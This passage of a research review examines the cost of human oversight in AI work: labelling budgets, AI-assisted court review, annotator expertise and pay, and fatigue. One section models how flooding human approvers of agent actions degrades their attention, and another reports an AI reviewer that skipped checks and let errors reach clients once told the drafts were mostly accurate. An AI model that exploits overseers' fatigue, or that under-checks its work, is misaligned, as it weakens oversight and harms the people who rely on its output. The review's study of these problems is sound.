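The evidence for this swap is weak, however. The error bars overlap at both budgets. If we treat the runs as independent, the two gaps are about 1.1 and 1.5 standard errors, and the four-point swing between them is about 1.8. Researchers usually want at least 2, and more than that with only three runs. Each figure is also the best of several mixes, which tends to inflate it. The swap is plausible, because choosing good labels carefully should help most when there are only a few, but the table can't establish it. The evidence is much stronger for the shift from all weak labels to none, because it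 appears with all four training methods.

The costs also exclude the small model's training data. The model learned its task from 8,000 correct answers, which would cost $8,000 at the experiment's prices, nearly twice the largest budget in the table. This omission doesn't matter if the model only stands in for cheap human labellers, but a developer who planned to produce weak labels with a small model would have to pay for those answers.

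The accuracies are now mainly of historical interest. Even in 2024, GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on a different test after training on only ten good labels. OpenAI's service accepted no fewer than ten, so Mallen and Belrose never found a budget at which weak labels helped the model. Llama-3 70B also needed fewer good labels than the 8B model. This somewhat supports Shlegeris's guess about fewer and more expensive labels, at least for tasks that a model can already partly do.

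Later papers study other mixtures. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) split a fixed budget between collecting correct answers and asking people which of two AI outputs they prefer. They prove that their method of choosing the split is the best possible as the amount of data grows. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) assigns some comparisons to people and the rest to a model, and assesses the split by how well it serves users with different preferences.

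*LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) shows that the same number of labels can differ greatly in cost. Classifiers trained on 1,497 human labels beat those trained on 1,497 model labels by 2.9 to 3.3 points on a standard accuracy measure. With 11,451 model labels, the gap shrank to between 1.1 and 2.3 points. All the model labelling, including a trial of three candidate models, cost less than 70 cents. The human set would have cost about $125 at the rate Hakimi and colleagues paid for their German TikTok labels, roughly 8 cents per comment. The human labels were still better, so both options may be on the frontier, but few buyers would pay well over a hundred times as much for one or two points.

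### When one option wins on both counts

Methods are easy to compare when one needs less human work and gives better results. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) seem to have found such a case in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant doesn't respond. Court staff in Los Angeles review up to 30,000 requests for default judgments in debt cases each year, spending about four minutes on each.

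The researchers had 66 law students check such cases against seven legal requirements. Half worked alone, and the rest saw an AI assistant's recommendation on each requirement, with quotations from the case files. The assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate, a relative improvement of 6.0%. They also took 25.9% less time, saving 12.8 seconds per requirement.

Worledge and colleagues also report how the assistant did without any human reviewer. Averaging their results over the seven requirements gives three options:

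| Reviewer | Accuracy | Human time per requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Student alone | 88.4% | 49 seconds |
| Student with assistant | 93.7% | 37 seconds |
| Assistant alone | 92.7% | none |

The student alone is off the frontier, regardless of how errors are weighed against human time. It is less clear whether the assisted student is on it. The extra point over the assistant alone takes 37 seconds of human time per requirement, and that advantage was not statistically significant. A court may well require a human decision anyway, for reasons other than accuracy.

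One-time work hardly changes the result. Both groups had the same 80 minutes of training, so it doesn't affect the difference between them, although it took longer than reviewing each student's 12 cases. The time spent building the assistant does affect it. If building it took 100 hours and it then saved 90 seconds per case, the court would recover the time after 4,000 cases, which is less than two months' work. Court staff already work faster than the students did, so the assistant would probably save them less time per case and the court would take longer to recover the 100 hours.

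### When a faster reviewer is a worse one

A reviewer can also save time by checking less. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested this with an AI model as the reviewer. The model checked one-page financial briefs, each with nine figures it could look up in company filings. Lijo instructed it to count each lookup as 3 minutes lost and each wrong figure that reached the client as 600 minutes lost.

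In one experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer this, it checked thoroughly and no errors got through. When Lijo told it that only 3% were wrong, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Per draft, this over-trust saved 21 minutes of checking but added 0.225 × 600 = 135 minutes later. If we counted only oversight time, the 21 minutes would look like a gain.

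On a chart of cost against score, both reviewers are on the frontier, since one is faster and the other more accurate. Choosing between them takes a price for errors. Lijo suggests reporting the price at which the choice flips:

break-even cost of an error = time saved per task / extra errors per task

Here it is about 95 minutes. If putting an error right takes less than that, the careless reviewer is the better choice.

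The 135 minutes follow directly from the 600 that Lijo chose, and Lijo also planted the errors. The experiment found that the reviewer looked less and missed more when it overestimated the quality of the drafts. Telling it to treat the stated error rate as unverified barely helped. The experiment used a single model with its costs written into its instructions, so the results are weak evidence of how people would behave.

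Lijo applies the same formula to an earlier experiment with human consultants, whose designers deliberately chose a task that the AI model handled badly. Consultants who had the model and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes, compared with 37.7 for those without it, but only 60.0% of them got the answer right, compared with 84.5%. The model therefore saves time overall only if a wrong answer loses the firm less than about 47 minutes. A firm that could catch and correct a wrong answer in half an hour would benefit from using the model, while one that would lose a day's work would do better without it.

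## Expertise: why hours by different people are not interchangeable

Giving two methods the same number of hours is fair only if the people working those hours are about equally good at the task. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* compared crowdworkers given a one-sentence instruction with trained annotators, mostly professional video creators. Both groups took about 15 minutes to describe a short video, but on a five-point scale the crowdworkers' descriptions averaged 3.2 and the trained annotators' averaged 5.0. The trained group also had detailed guidelines, first drafts by a model and reviewers who corrected mistakes, so training may explain only part of the gap. The scores also came from the project's own best annotators, who had learned its standards. Even so, the two groups would look the same in a report that gave only the time spent per video.

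### Four things that papers call expertise

When a paper calls its labellers experts, it may mean any of these:

- credentials, such as a degree, a licence or years in a profession
- training for the task, such as practice on examples with feedback
- selection by test, where only people who pass a trial get the work
- demonstrated accuracy, or how often a person is right on items like those in the study.

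Measured accuracy is more direct evidence of good judgements than credentials and training, which are reasons to expect them. A selection test falls in between, depending on its length and how closely it resembles the work.

*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) used "experts" and crowdworkers for different tasks. The experts were three postgraduate students of language processing with excellent English, who earned $30 an hour. The account of their recruitment includes no test or accuracy figure. The crowdworkers needed a 90% approval rate for past work, had to pass a test that mirrored their task, and were given hidden check questions with known answers. The experts may have been excellent, but readers have better evidence that the crowdworkers could do their job.

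"Trained" can be just as vague. The ten trained annotators in *TRACER* had at least a two-year degree and about a year of general experience labelling data for AI, rather than practice at the task in question.

A short test lets some weak candidates through. *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) recruited freelancers who had earned over $50,000 on Upwork and kept those who got nine of ten trial items right. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a 38% chance of passing such a test. The project had a second person verify every label, which reduces the risk but adds hours.

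### What it costs to train an annotator

The video project needed people who could tell, for instance, whether a camera moves forward or just zooms in. A new annotator typically took 1.5 to 3 months of paid training to reach 90% accuracy on exams. (The paper's main text mentions only a month of training, which may be only part of the time needed to reach 90%.) Training was the project's largest single cost and the main reason it stopped at about 4,000 videos.

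Suppose each of the roughly 20 people who wrote the final descriptions trained for ten hours a week. That comes to between 65 and 130 hours per person. Each then described about 200 videos, so training adds 20 to 39 minutes to every 15 minutes of actual work.

Selection took time as well. More than 600 people applied, and the exams covered over 150 videos. If every applicant took all the exams and spent a minute on each video, they would have worked 1,500 hours in total, compared with about 1,000 hours for describing the 4,000 videos. If nobody paid the applicants for that time, it wouldn't appear in any budget.

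Professional credentials partly replaced training. Most professionals scored 80–90% within two or three exams, so presumably much of their training went into gaining the last few points. A few motivated non-professionals also reached a professional level, but they took more than three months.

### A case where training examples didn't help

Chan, Yong and Bach (2025), in *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, asked seven computer science graduate students who work with language models to predict whether a model's answer to a harmful request would be safe. The participants saw the request and the reasoning that the model wrote out before answering. Only one of the two groups could study 100 examples with the correct answers before everyone judged 60 test items.

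| Group | F1 score | Accuracy | Agreement (Fleiss' κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the 100 examples | 0.52 ± 0.05 | 76% ± 8 | 0.29 |
| Without them | 0.57 ± 0.11 | 78% ± 7 | 0.50 |

The F1 score combines the share of safe answers that people found with the share of their "safe" predictions that were right. Agreement is 0 at chance level and 1 if everyone gives the same answers.

The group with the examples did worse on all three measures, but this is very weak evidence that training does harm. Each group had only three or four people, and a two-point difference in accuracy on 60 items is about one item. If the ± figures are standard deviations across people, the difference in F1 is less than one standard error. A study this small also can't rule out a moderate benefit from training.

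It also isn't clear how much anyone trained. One participant estimated that studying the examples properly would take at least 12 hours, and another estimate, in a footnote, was 20. But the longest study time in the participants' feedback is "over an hour", and one person found the task intuitive enough not to refer back to the examples. The experiment therefore tests access to examples more than it tests training.

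Another possibility is that the examples contained little for a person to learn. Participants reported that a model could call a request illegal in its reasoning and then help anyway. Chan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations for the same 100 examples, and it beat both groups and GPT-4.1 reading the text. Some of the useful information was apparently in the activations and not in the words. By contrast, annotators who know what to look for can see camera movements in the video. A developer who is unsure which kind of task they have could train a few people and test them before paying to train the rest.

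### When experts disagree

Paying more for better judges assumes that better judges are more often right. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) studies a task where "right" is hard to define. Three certified psychiatrists with 4, 8 and 13 years of clinical experience rated 360 chatbot responses to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales, they scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and the severity of potential harm.

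They agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variation in the ratings that reflects real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the factors. By a common guideline, anything below 0.40 is poor. Disagreement was greater for responses about suicide than for those about ADHD, though only by 0.14 points on the five-point scale. According to the abstract, suicide and self-harm produced the most disagreement, but in the paper's table, responses about hallucinations produced slightly more.

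The usual remedy is to average more raters. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

To reach 0.75, which the same guideline calls excellent, a developer would need 8 psychiatrists for the factor with the best agreement and 32 for the one with the worst. These estimates are rough because they are extrapolated from three people, but they suggest that averaging could multiply the cost several times.

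Even then, the developer would have a stable average opinion that may not be correct. The psychiatrists agreed least on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system and points to professional help. One psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response explicitly said it came from an AI and not a professional. Another was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the lenient psychiatrist gave a 4, the strict one gave a 2 in 96% of cases. The average of those scores is 3, which the scoring guide defines as a partial disclaimer from a chatbot that is still slightly too directive, and neither psychiatrist thought that description was right.

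Jafari and colleagues argue that more discussion wouldn't fix this, because the psychiatrists hold different but defensible views of good care. One psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response." That seems right for some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. The boundaries scale mixes at least two questions, whether the response contains a disclaimer and whether it oversteps into treatment, and splitting them might help. Measured agreement also falls when one rater is consistently stricter than the others. This would matter less in RLHF, because a rater's general strictness cancels out when they compare responses.

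There is also a problem with the claim that each psychiatrist followed one coherent outlook. The strict psychiatrist gave the highest scores on the two harm scales, which Jafari and colleagues take to mean that this psychiatrist saw more danger. But in the published scoring guide a 5 means no foreseeable harm, so a high score should indicate less danger.

The study had no crowdworkers for comparison, so psychiatrists may still be much better than other people at spotting a dangerous response. But on a question like boundaries, a developer who hires a psychiatrist is partly paying for that psychiatrist's view of what a chatbot should do. Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their clinical outlook in advance, keeping their ratings separate, and sending the most contested cases to human review. These steps are sensible, but they take more expert hours per item.

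### What specialists earn

Recruiters for AI companies have advertised $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg. The headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) gives a higher figure, and the column says one recruitment company, Mercor, pays around 30,000 people by the hour. Advertised rates and headlines overrepresent the top of the market, so typical pay may be much lower.

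Academic projects pay far less. The legal experts who checked questions and answers for *KoBLEX* (2025), a test of Korean law, earned 40,000 won an hour, or about $30. *MRMR* (2025), which describes itself as an expert-level benchmark, matched questions to annotators' university subjects and paid a base rate of $7.

PYMNTS also reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, the platform that supplied the labellers for the German TikTok comments. If a paper says only that it recruited people on Prolific, readers can't tell whether those people were specialists.

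### Weighting hours by pay or listing them by skill

One way to add up hours by different people is to weight them by pay. If an hour of crowdwork at $10 counts as one, an hour at $400 counts as 40. This gives a single total and reflects how scarce a skill is, at least when everyone works in the same labour market. It works less well when workers come from different labour markets. *SafeTutors* (2026), a safety test for AI tutors, paid three groups at different rates, and the table lists them alongside the lawyers and unpaid workers.

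| Who | Pay per hour | What ten hours count as |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers, or researchers labelling their own data | $0 | 0 |
| Undergraduates with two years of study in the subject (*SafeTutors*) | $5 | 5 |
| Crowdworkers (*SafeTutors*) | $10 | 10 |
| Doctoral students with teaching experience (*SafeTutors*) | $15 | 15 |
| Korean legal experts (*KoBLEX*) | $30 | 30 |
| Civil rights attorneys (PYMNTS) | $400 | 400 |

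Weighting hours by pay counts a physics student's hour as half a crowdworker's, and an American lawyer's as 13 times a Korean lawyer's. Pay can differ this way within a single project. In *GENDIS* (2026), which labelled YouTube comments from three countries, annotators earned about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya. Annotators judged comments from their own country, so a Kenyan couldn't simply have replaced an Indian, but nothing suggests that a day of the Kenyan's work took more skill.

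The type of contract also affects pay, and can affect it more than a degree does. *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) paid student assistants €13.52 or €15.21 an hour, depending on whether they had a bachelor's degree, but paid students on short contracts about €18.30.

Pricing hours by what people were paid works worst when the work was unpaid. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of how papers describe their labellers, records work as "Free" if volunteers did it, students did it as unrewarded coursework, or researchers labelled their own data. Researchers may know the task better than anyone they could hire, but their hours would be priced at zero. Chan and colleagues thank their seven participants by name and mention no payment, although one participant said that careful work would deserve at least $20 an hour. Valuing unpaid hours at the cost of hiring a replacement avoids pricing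 them at zero, but someone still has to choose the rate.

The alternative is to list hours by skill level, such as 200 hours by crowdworkers and 10 by lawyers. The list is useful only if it defines each level by the people's credentials, how they trained, which test they passed and how accurate they were. It also doesn't give a single total, so it doesn't always show which of two methods costs less. But readers can calculate a total from the list using their own wage rates. They couldn't recover the list from a total, because 400 weighted hours could mean 400 hours of crowdwork or ten hours of a lawyer's work.

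A list also shows when the choice depends on local pay. Suppose two methods reach the same score, one with 200 hours of crowdwork and the other with 10 hours from a lawyer. The lawyer is cheaper if their hour costs less than 20 times a crowdworker's. At $10 an hour, the crowdwork costs $2,000, while the lawyer costs $300 at the Korean rate and $4,000 at the American rate.

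## Fatigue: how the quality of judgement changes with workload

Even a list of hours by skill level counts a person's eighth hour of the day the same as the first, though judgements made in the eighth may be worse. Fatigue is a decline in the quality of a person's judgements as work accumulates. If the decline is steep, two studies with the same labellers, hours and pay can produce judgements of quite different quality. Researchers have found it hard to establish how steep it is, partly because several other things look like fatigue.

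### Fatigue and what resembles it

| Cause | What happens | Sign that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Errors increase as work accumulates | Quality recovers after rest |
| Boredom | Attention wanders because the work is monotonous | Quality recovers after a change of task, without rest |
| Drift | The person gradually reads the instructions differently | Repeated items get different answers, mostly in one direction, and rest doesn't reverse this |
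| Learning | The person gets better with practice | Judgements become faster and more accurate, and stay so the next day |
| Distress | Harmful material affects the person's mood or attention | The change follows how much harmful material the person has seen, not how many items |

The causes overlap in practice. Someone who has compared chatbot answers for three hours may be tired and bored but also more skilled than at the start. *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering* also lists stress and motivation among the influences on how far performance falls.

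Researchers can detect most of these signs only by placing repeated items and items with known answers at different points in a session. Speed and agreement between labellers are easier to record, but a change in either can fit several rows of the table. For example, a labeller who speeds up may have learned the task or stopped reading carefully.

### Evidence from labelling projects

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, recorded the time of every judgement in a project whose results at first suggest fatigue. Three students labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. Over seven batches, their agreement fell from 92 to 60 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9, which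 the researchers interpreted as a sign of labelling without much thought. This trend was consistent for only two of the three students.

However, runs also lengthen when one label becomes more common. A careful annotator labelling tweets in random order, with the final dataset's mix of labels, would produce runs averaging about 1.6. A modest change in the tweets could therefore explain much of the increase. The later batches also coincided with tests and the end of the semester, so the students may have been busy rather than tired from labelling.

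The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label at the same time share a similar context and energy level. The students may also have sat together and talked. They couldn't see each other's labels, but all three labelled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, which is a lot for people working separately. If they did talk, the early agreement was inflated, and the later fall is weaker evidence about the quality of their judgement.

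The students' speed did not help detect the decline in agreement. The typical time per tweet fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but most of that drop came before agreement fell, and the students hadn't rushed the tweets they disagreed on.

Henley and Piorkowski (2024) provide even weaker evidence in *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data*. They tested a labelling tool on ten people and concluded that annotators show signs of fatigue after an hour of annotating. But each person labelled for only two 25-minute blocks, and the paper reports no measure of fatigue. All ten completed more labels in the second block than in the first, which suggests they were learning the task.

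A much larger study found almost no decline. Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016), in *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, analysed about nine million annotations by crowdworkers over three to nine months. Among people who did at least 100 tasks, accuracy changed little between the start and end of their time on the project:

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
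| Writing questions and answers about images | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking those questions and answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

This is good evidence against a steady decline over weeks or months. It is weaker evidence about a single long session, because the analysis follows each worker's whole time on the project, which for many people included plenty of rest. Workers had more freedom than a labeller on a fixed shift, because they could stop whenever they liked and had two and a half hours for an image task that took about four minutes. People who tired quickly may also have left before reaching 100 tasks.

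### Evidence from watching for rare events

Psychologists have studied a related problem since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth tested how well people watch for occasional signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews this research. In Mackworth's experiments, people missed more signals after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to pay attention had no effect. A telephone call provides little rest, so boredom probably accounts for some of the decline. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* reports that the decline typically sets in within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15.

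These experiments are more like watching an agent and blocking its dangerous actions than like comparing two answers. Most of the time, neither the people in the experiments nor someone overseeing an agent needs to act.

A falling detection rate doesn't show what has gone wrong. Suppose an overseer at first blocks 90% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 10% of safe ones. An hour later, the overseer blocks only 80% of the dangerous ones. The standard model of such decisions, signal detection theory, allows at least three explanations:

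- The overseer has become worse at telling dangerous actions from safe ones, and still blocks 10% of the safe ones.
- The overseer can tell them apart as well as before but wants more evidence before acting. Wrongful blocks then fall to about 4%.
- The overseer isn't looking for a ninth of the time and misses everything then. Wrongful blocks fall to about 9%.

If the second explanation is right, clearer instructions about when to block might fix the problem, while the third calls for breaks or a second person. But the rates of wrongful blocks under the first and third explanations differ by only one percentage point, so it would take thousands of safe actions to tell them apart. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that many vigilance tasks produce too few false alarms for this kind of analysis. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*,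 call the decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause is still disputed after 75 years.

### Evidence from long shifts of skilled work

Findings differ for skilled work with pauses. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) studied 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis before seeing the data.

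Different patients may call at different times of day, so the researchers compared nurses during the hours when shifts overlap. In the early afternoon, one group had worked for 6.5 hours on average and another for 0.6, and both took calls from the same queue. The researchers also compared calls just before and just after breaks. They expected tired nurses to fall back on their usual rating more often and to choose higher urgency to be safe, but found neither effect. In every main test, the data were at least 22 times as likely if fatigue made no difference as if it had the predicted effect.

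The study didn't measure whether the ratings were correct, so tired nurses could have made more mistakes without changing their habits. Their workday was also rather different from that of a person who judges hundreds of short items. They handled only about 21 calls in a typical shift, with several minutes between calls, a lunch break and one or two shorter breaks.

Other studies do report a decline. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts in which financial analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Andersson and colleagues object that most such studies didn't fix their analysis in advance, and that researchers can explain many different patterns as fatigue after seeing the results. The analysts' study at least measured accuracy, but the news may also be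 unusually difficult on days with many forecasts.

The evidence that judgement declines is strong for people watching continuously for rare events and weak for people doing varied work with breaks. Comparing chatbot answers probably falls in between. A labelling company could test this by copying the Swedish design, with staggered shifts and items drawn at random from one queue, and adding items with known answers.

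### A model in which more review lets more danger through

Many AI agent systems ask a person to approve risky actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep getting these requests stop paying close attention to them. The paper recommends rotating overseers and training them to recognise fatigue.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what this could do to safety. An automated guard gives each proposed action a risk score, then either allows the action or sends it to a human reviewer. The reviewer's reliability r is the chance of catching a dangerous action:

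r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

Load is the number of actions the reviewer has received so far, and capacity is the number they can review before tiring. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th action. Reliability then falls by 0.02 per action, to 0.6 at the 45th and 0.2 at the 65th, where it stays. Average reliability over the first 65 actions is about 0.75.

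Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions by coding agents, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. For each capacity, the table shows the share of actions that the guard should send to the reviewer to let the least danger through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 actions | 64% | 56% | 69% |
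| 25 actions | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 actions | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, 57% of dangerous actions get through if the guard sends everything for review, compared with 42% if it sends about two thirds. Sending everything does worse because harmless actions use up the reviewer's attention. Adding one harmless action near the start of a long queue moves every later action back one place. Forty of those later actions fall on the sloping part of the curve, where each review becomes two percentage points less reliable, so the total loss equals 0.8 of a fully reliable review.

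The order of the actions also affects how much danger gets through. If the reviewer saw all 125 actions in random order, the formula implies they would let through about 52% of the danger on average. Turan's figure of 57% is higher, probably because the dangerous actions came somewhat later in the list.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve instead of measuring it, so none of this is evidence about real reviewers. As Turan acknowledges, the result follows directly from that assumption, and a study with people is still to come. Measured declines can be much gentler. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1997 study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings. That is about 0.12 points per reading, while Turan's reviewer loses two points per item, roughly 17 times as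 much. At the radiologists' rate, a needless request at the start of a queue of 100 would mean losing about 0.12 of a review, not 0.8.

Other researchers have assumed different curves. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) assumes that fatigue begins at 50 annotations and lowers performance by 2% at each of a series of thresholds. There were no data from which to estimate the 2%. Zhang and colleagues assume that people first improve as they warm up and then decline as they tire. Their system uses the number of cases a simulated person has handled to decide whether that person or an AI model should take the next one.

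Zhang and colleagues found that their system's advantage depended on how quickly people tired. On one set of images, they scored each system by its average accuracy over all ways of splitting the cases between person and AI. When each system was trained on the fatigue pattern it would face, their own beat the best alternative by 0.8 points for people who barely tired, 3.8 for people who tired normally and 5.0 for people who tired quickly. A developer who doesn't know how quickly the company's reviewers tire can't tell whether such a system is worth building.

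### When tiredness or distress pushes judgements one way

So far, fatigue has meant more random mistakes, which extra labels tend to average out. But if tired or distressed people consistently prefer a different kind of answer, extra labels don't help, as with biased AI labels.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that this may happen in RLHF. Suppose that labellers in their normal state prefer answer A to answer B with probability p₀. In an altered state, such as distress, the probability is p₀ + δ. If a fraction f of the judgements come from people in that state, the average preference is

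p̄ = (1 − f) × p₀ + f × (p₀ + δ) = p₀ + f × δ

The formula doesn't include the number of labels, so collecting more of them doesn't reduce the bias. Suppose people in their normal state are evenly split between two answers, a fifth of judgements come from the altered state, and that state raises the share choosing one answer by 15 percentage points. The average share for that answer is then 53% instead of 50%. With 100 independent labels, random error is about 5 points, which is enough to hide the shift. With 10,000 labels, random error falls to half a point but the average is still 53%, so the developer becomes more confident in a wrong estimate.

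A tired labeller who clicks at random pulls preferences towards 50% but doesn't change which answer comes out ahead. The same is true of one who always picks the answer on the left, if the software places answers at random. One who favours confident-sounding answers would be a bigger problem, because that could change which answer comes out ahead.

Shared working conditions make the bias harder to detect. If people in the same team react similarly, their judgements are correlated. For teams of n people with correlation ρ, the effective number of independent judgements is the actual number divided by 1 + (n − 1) × ρ. With teams of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 judgements carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes estimates of the average bias much less precise, though it doesn't change the average bias itself. Labellers who share a bias may also agree,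 so a check on agreement can miss it.

Training can then enlarge a small bias. A reward model that fits the shifted preference exactly gives answer A an advantage of about 0.12 points. In RLHF, a penalty keeps the trained model close to its starting point, and a weaker penalty gives the reward more influence. If the penalty strength is 0.1, the ideal solution multiplies the odds of A relative to B by exp(0.12 / 0.1), or about 3.3. Real training doesn't reach the ideal solution, so the actual effect could be quite different.

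Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on distress. Labellers may read about abuse, violence or self-harm during preference work, or may already be strained from other jobs, such as moderating harmful posts. They hypothesise that strained labellers start to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation over answers that move on to practical help. A model trained on their preferences might then do the same with users in crisis.

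This hypothesis is untested, and all the numbers above are illustrative. There is evidence that content moderators work under conditions associated with lasting psychological strain, including repeated exposure to disturbing material, high volumes of work and little support. That is reason enough to protect them, even if strain doesn't affect their labels. But this evidence doesn't show whether strain changes which chatbot answers people prefer, or in which direction.

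A test would need each labeller's time on task, breaks and earlier exposure to harmful material, linked to their judgements. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these records are usually unavailable to outside researchers. Timestamps are more common, and labeller IDs are sometimes available. With both, researchers could reconstruct part of the record, much as Andersson and colleagues worked out nurses' shifts and breaks from the times of their calls. Exposure to harmful material in another job would still be missing. The pilot study that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose examines the answers of finished models, so it can't establish whether the labellers' state caused any pattern it finds.

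### Why total hours are not enough

The cost formula gives the same result whether someone reviews 65 actions in one sitting or in three. Under Turan's curve with a capacity of 25, one sitting gives an average reliability of 0.75. Three sittings of about 22 actions each give 1.0, if we also assume that rest between sittings restores the reviewer completely. With a flatter curve, the difference might be negligible. A reader who knows only the total hours can't tell which case applies, so a useful account of oversight cost also needs session lengths and the breaks between them.

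Breaks affect cost as well as quality. Ten minutes of paid rest after every 50 minutes of work adds 20% to paid hours. If people are paid for breaks in one study but rest in their own time in another, the first study looks more expensive even when the work is identical. Limits on exposure to harmful material can also spread the same number of hours over more days or more people, and extra people need training.

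The order of the work matters most when the same people judge two methods. If they always see method A's answers in the first hour and method B's in the second, fatigue can make B look worse, and learning can make it look better. Henley and Piorkowski avoided this problem by having half their participants start with each tool. Randomly mixing the two methods' answers within each session also works and adds no judging time.

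## RLHF: papers count labels more often than hours

RLHF papers are often vague about how long labellers worked, which readers need to know before they can ask how the sessions were arranged. The broadest evidence on what researchers disclose comes from the neighbouring field of natural language processing, where *Who Annotates in NLP?* audited 2,667 labelling tasks in 1,603 papers.

### What the 2026 audit found

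The researchers searched the titles and abstracts of papers from six venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms, such as "human evaluation" and "crowdsourcing". Gemini-3.1-Pro, a Google model, then filled in a form with 26 categories for every labelling task it found. To check the model, 12 academics and students coded 72 other tasks by hand and settled their disagreements. The model matched the settled codes 79.9% of the time, about as often as two people had matched each other (79.2%).

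The table shows how many tasks came with each detail. The figures for headcount, pay and items per person, and all the figures by period, come from adding up counts in the paper's appendix.

| Detail | All tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people were recruited | 90.4% | 87% | 92% |
| Expertise | 86.5% | 86% | 87% |
| Number of items | 86.0% | 88% | 85% |
| Number of people | 63.0% | 49% | 68% |
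| Whether people were paid | 55.9% | 37% | 63% |
| Guidelines that others could reuse | 34.1% | 20% | 40% |
| Amount of pay | 27.9% | 18% | 32% |
| Language proficiency | 24.0% | 18% | 26% |
| Items per person | 22.7% | 16% | 25% |
| Training | 18.7% | 13% | 21% |

None of the 26 categories records time, so the audit doesn't show how often papers report hours. The closest measure of workload is the number of items per person, which is missing for more than three quarters of tasks. The amount of pay doesn't reliably show hours worked either, because the form accepts an hourly wage, a price per item or a lump sum.

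Some of the higher rates also overstate how often papers report these details. The 86.5% for expertise includes 39.8% of tasks that the model coded as needing no special knowledge, whether or not the paper described the labellers. The model recorded an actual level of expertise for only 46.7% of tasks. The figure for pay also includes cases where the model only inferred that the work was unpaid.

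The model was least reliable on some of the details that papers report most. It matched the human codes on 53% of tasks for expertise, 58% for the number of items and 59% for recruitment, compared with 91% for the amount of pay. Many of these mismatches may be about which value a paper gives, such as "medium" or "high" expertise, rather than whether it gives one. The researchers also warn that their search terms favour papers that emphasise their human labelling, so the true reporting rates may be lower.

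The finding most relevant to RLHF is that researchers were much more likely to report details of quality control, recruitment and pay for tasks that created a dataset than for tasks in which people evaluated a model's output. The purpose of the task predicted disclosure better than the year of publication did. RLHF often involves both kinds of work. The main result for InstructGPT, for example, is how often people prefer its answers, which is the kind of evaluation that researchers document less well.

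In 2022, the field introduced a checklist of questions for authors about their data and annotation. To see whether it helped, the researchers scored each task by the share of applicable details that its paper reports. The average score rose between 2018 and 2021, went up slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly. They found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement, and suggest that the checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading. Scores for dataset tasks levelled off at the same time, so the growing number of evaluation tasks doesn't fully explain the slower rise. With only four years on each side, it is hard to say what would have happened without the checklist.

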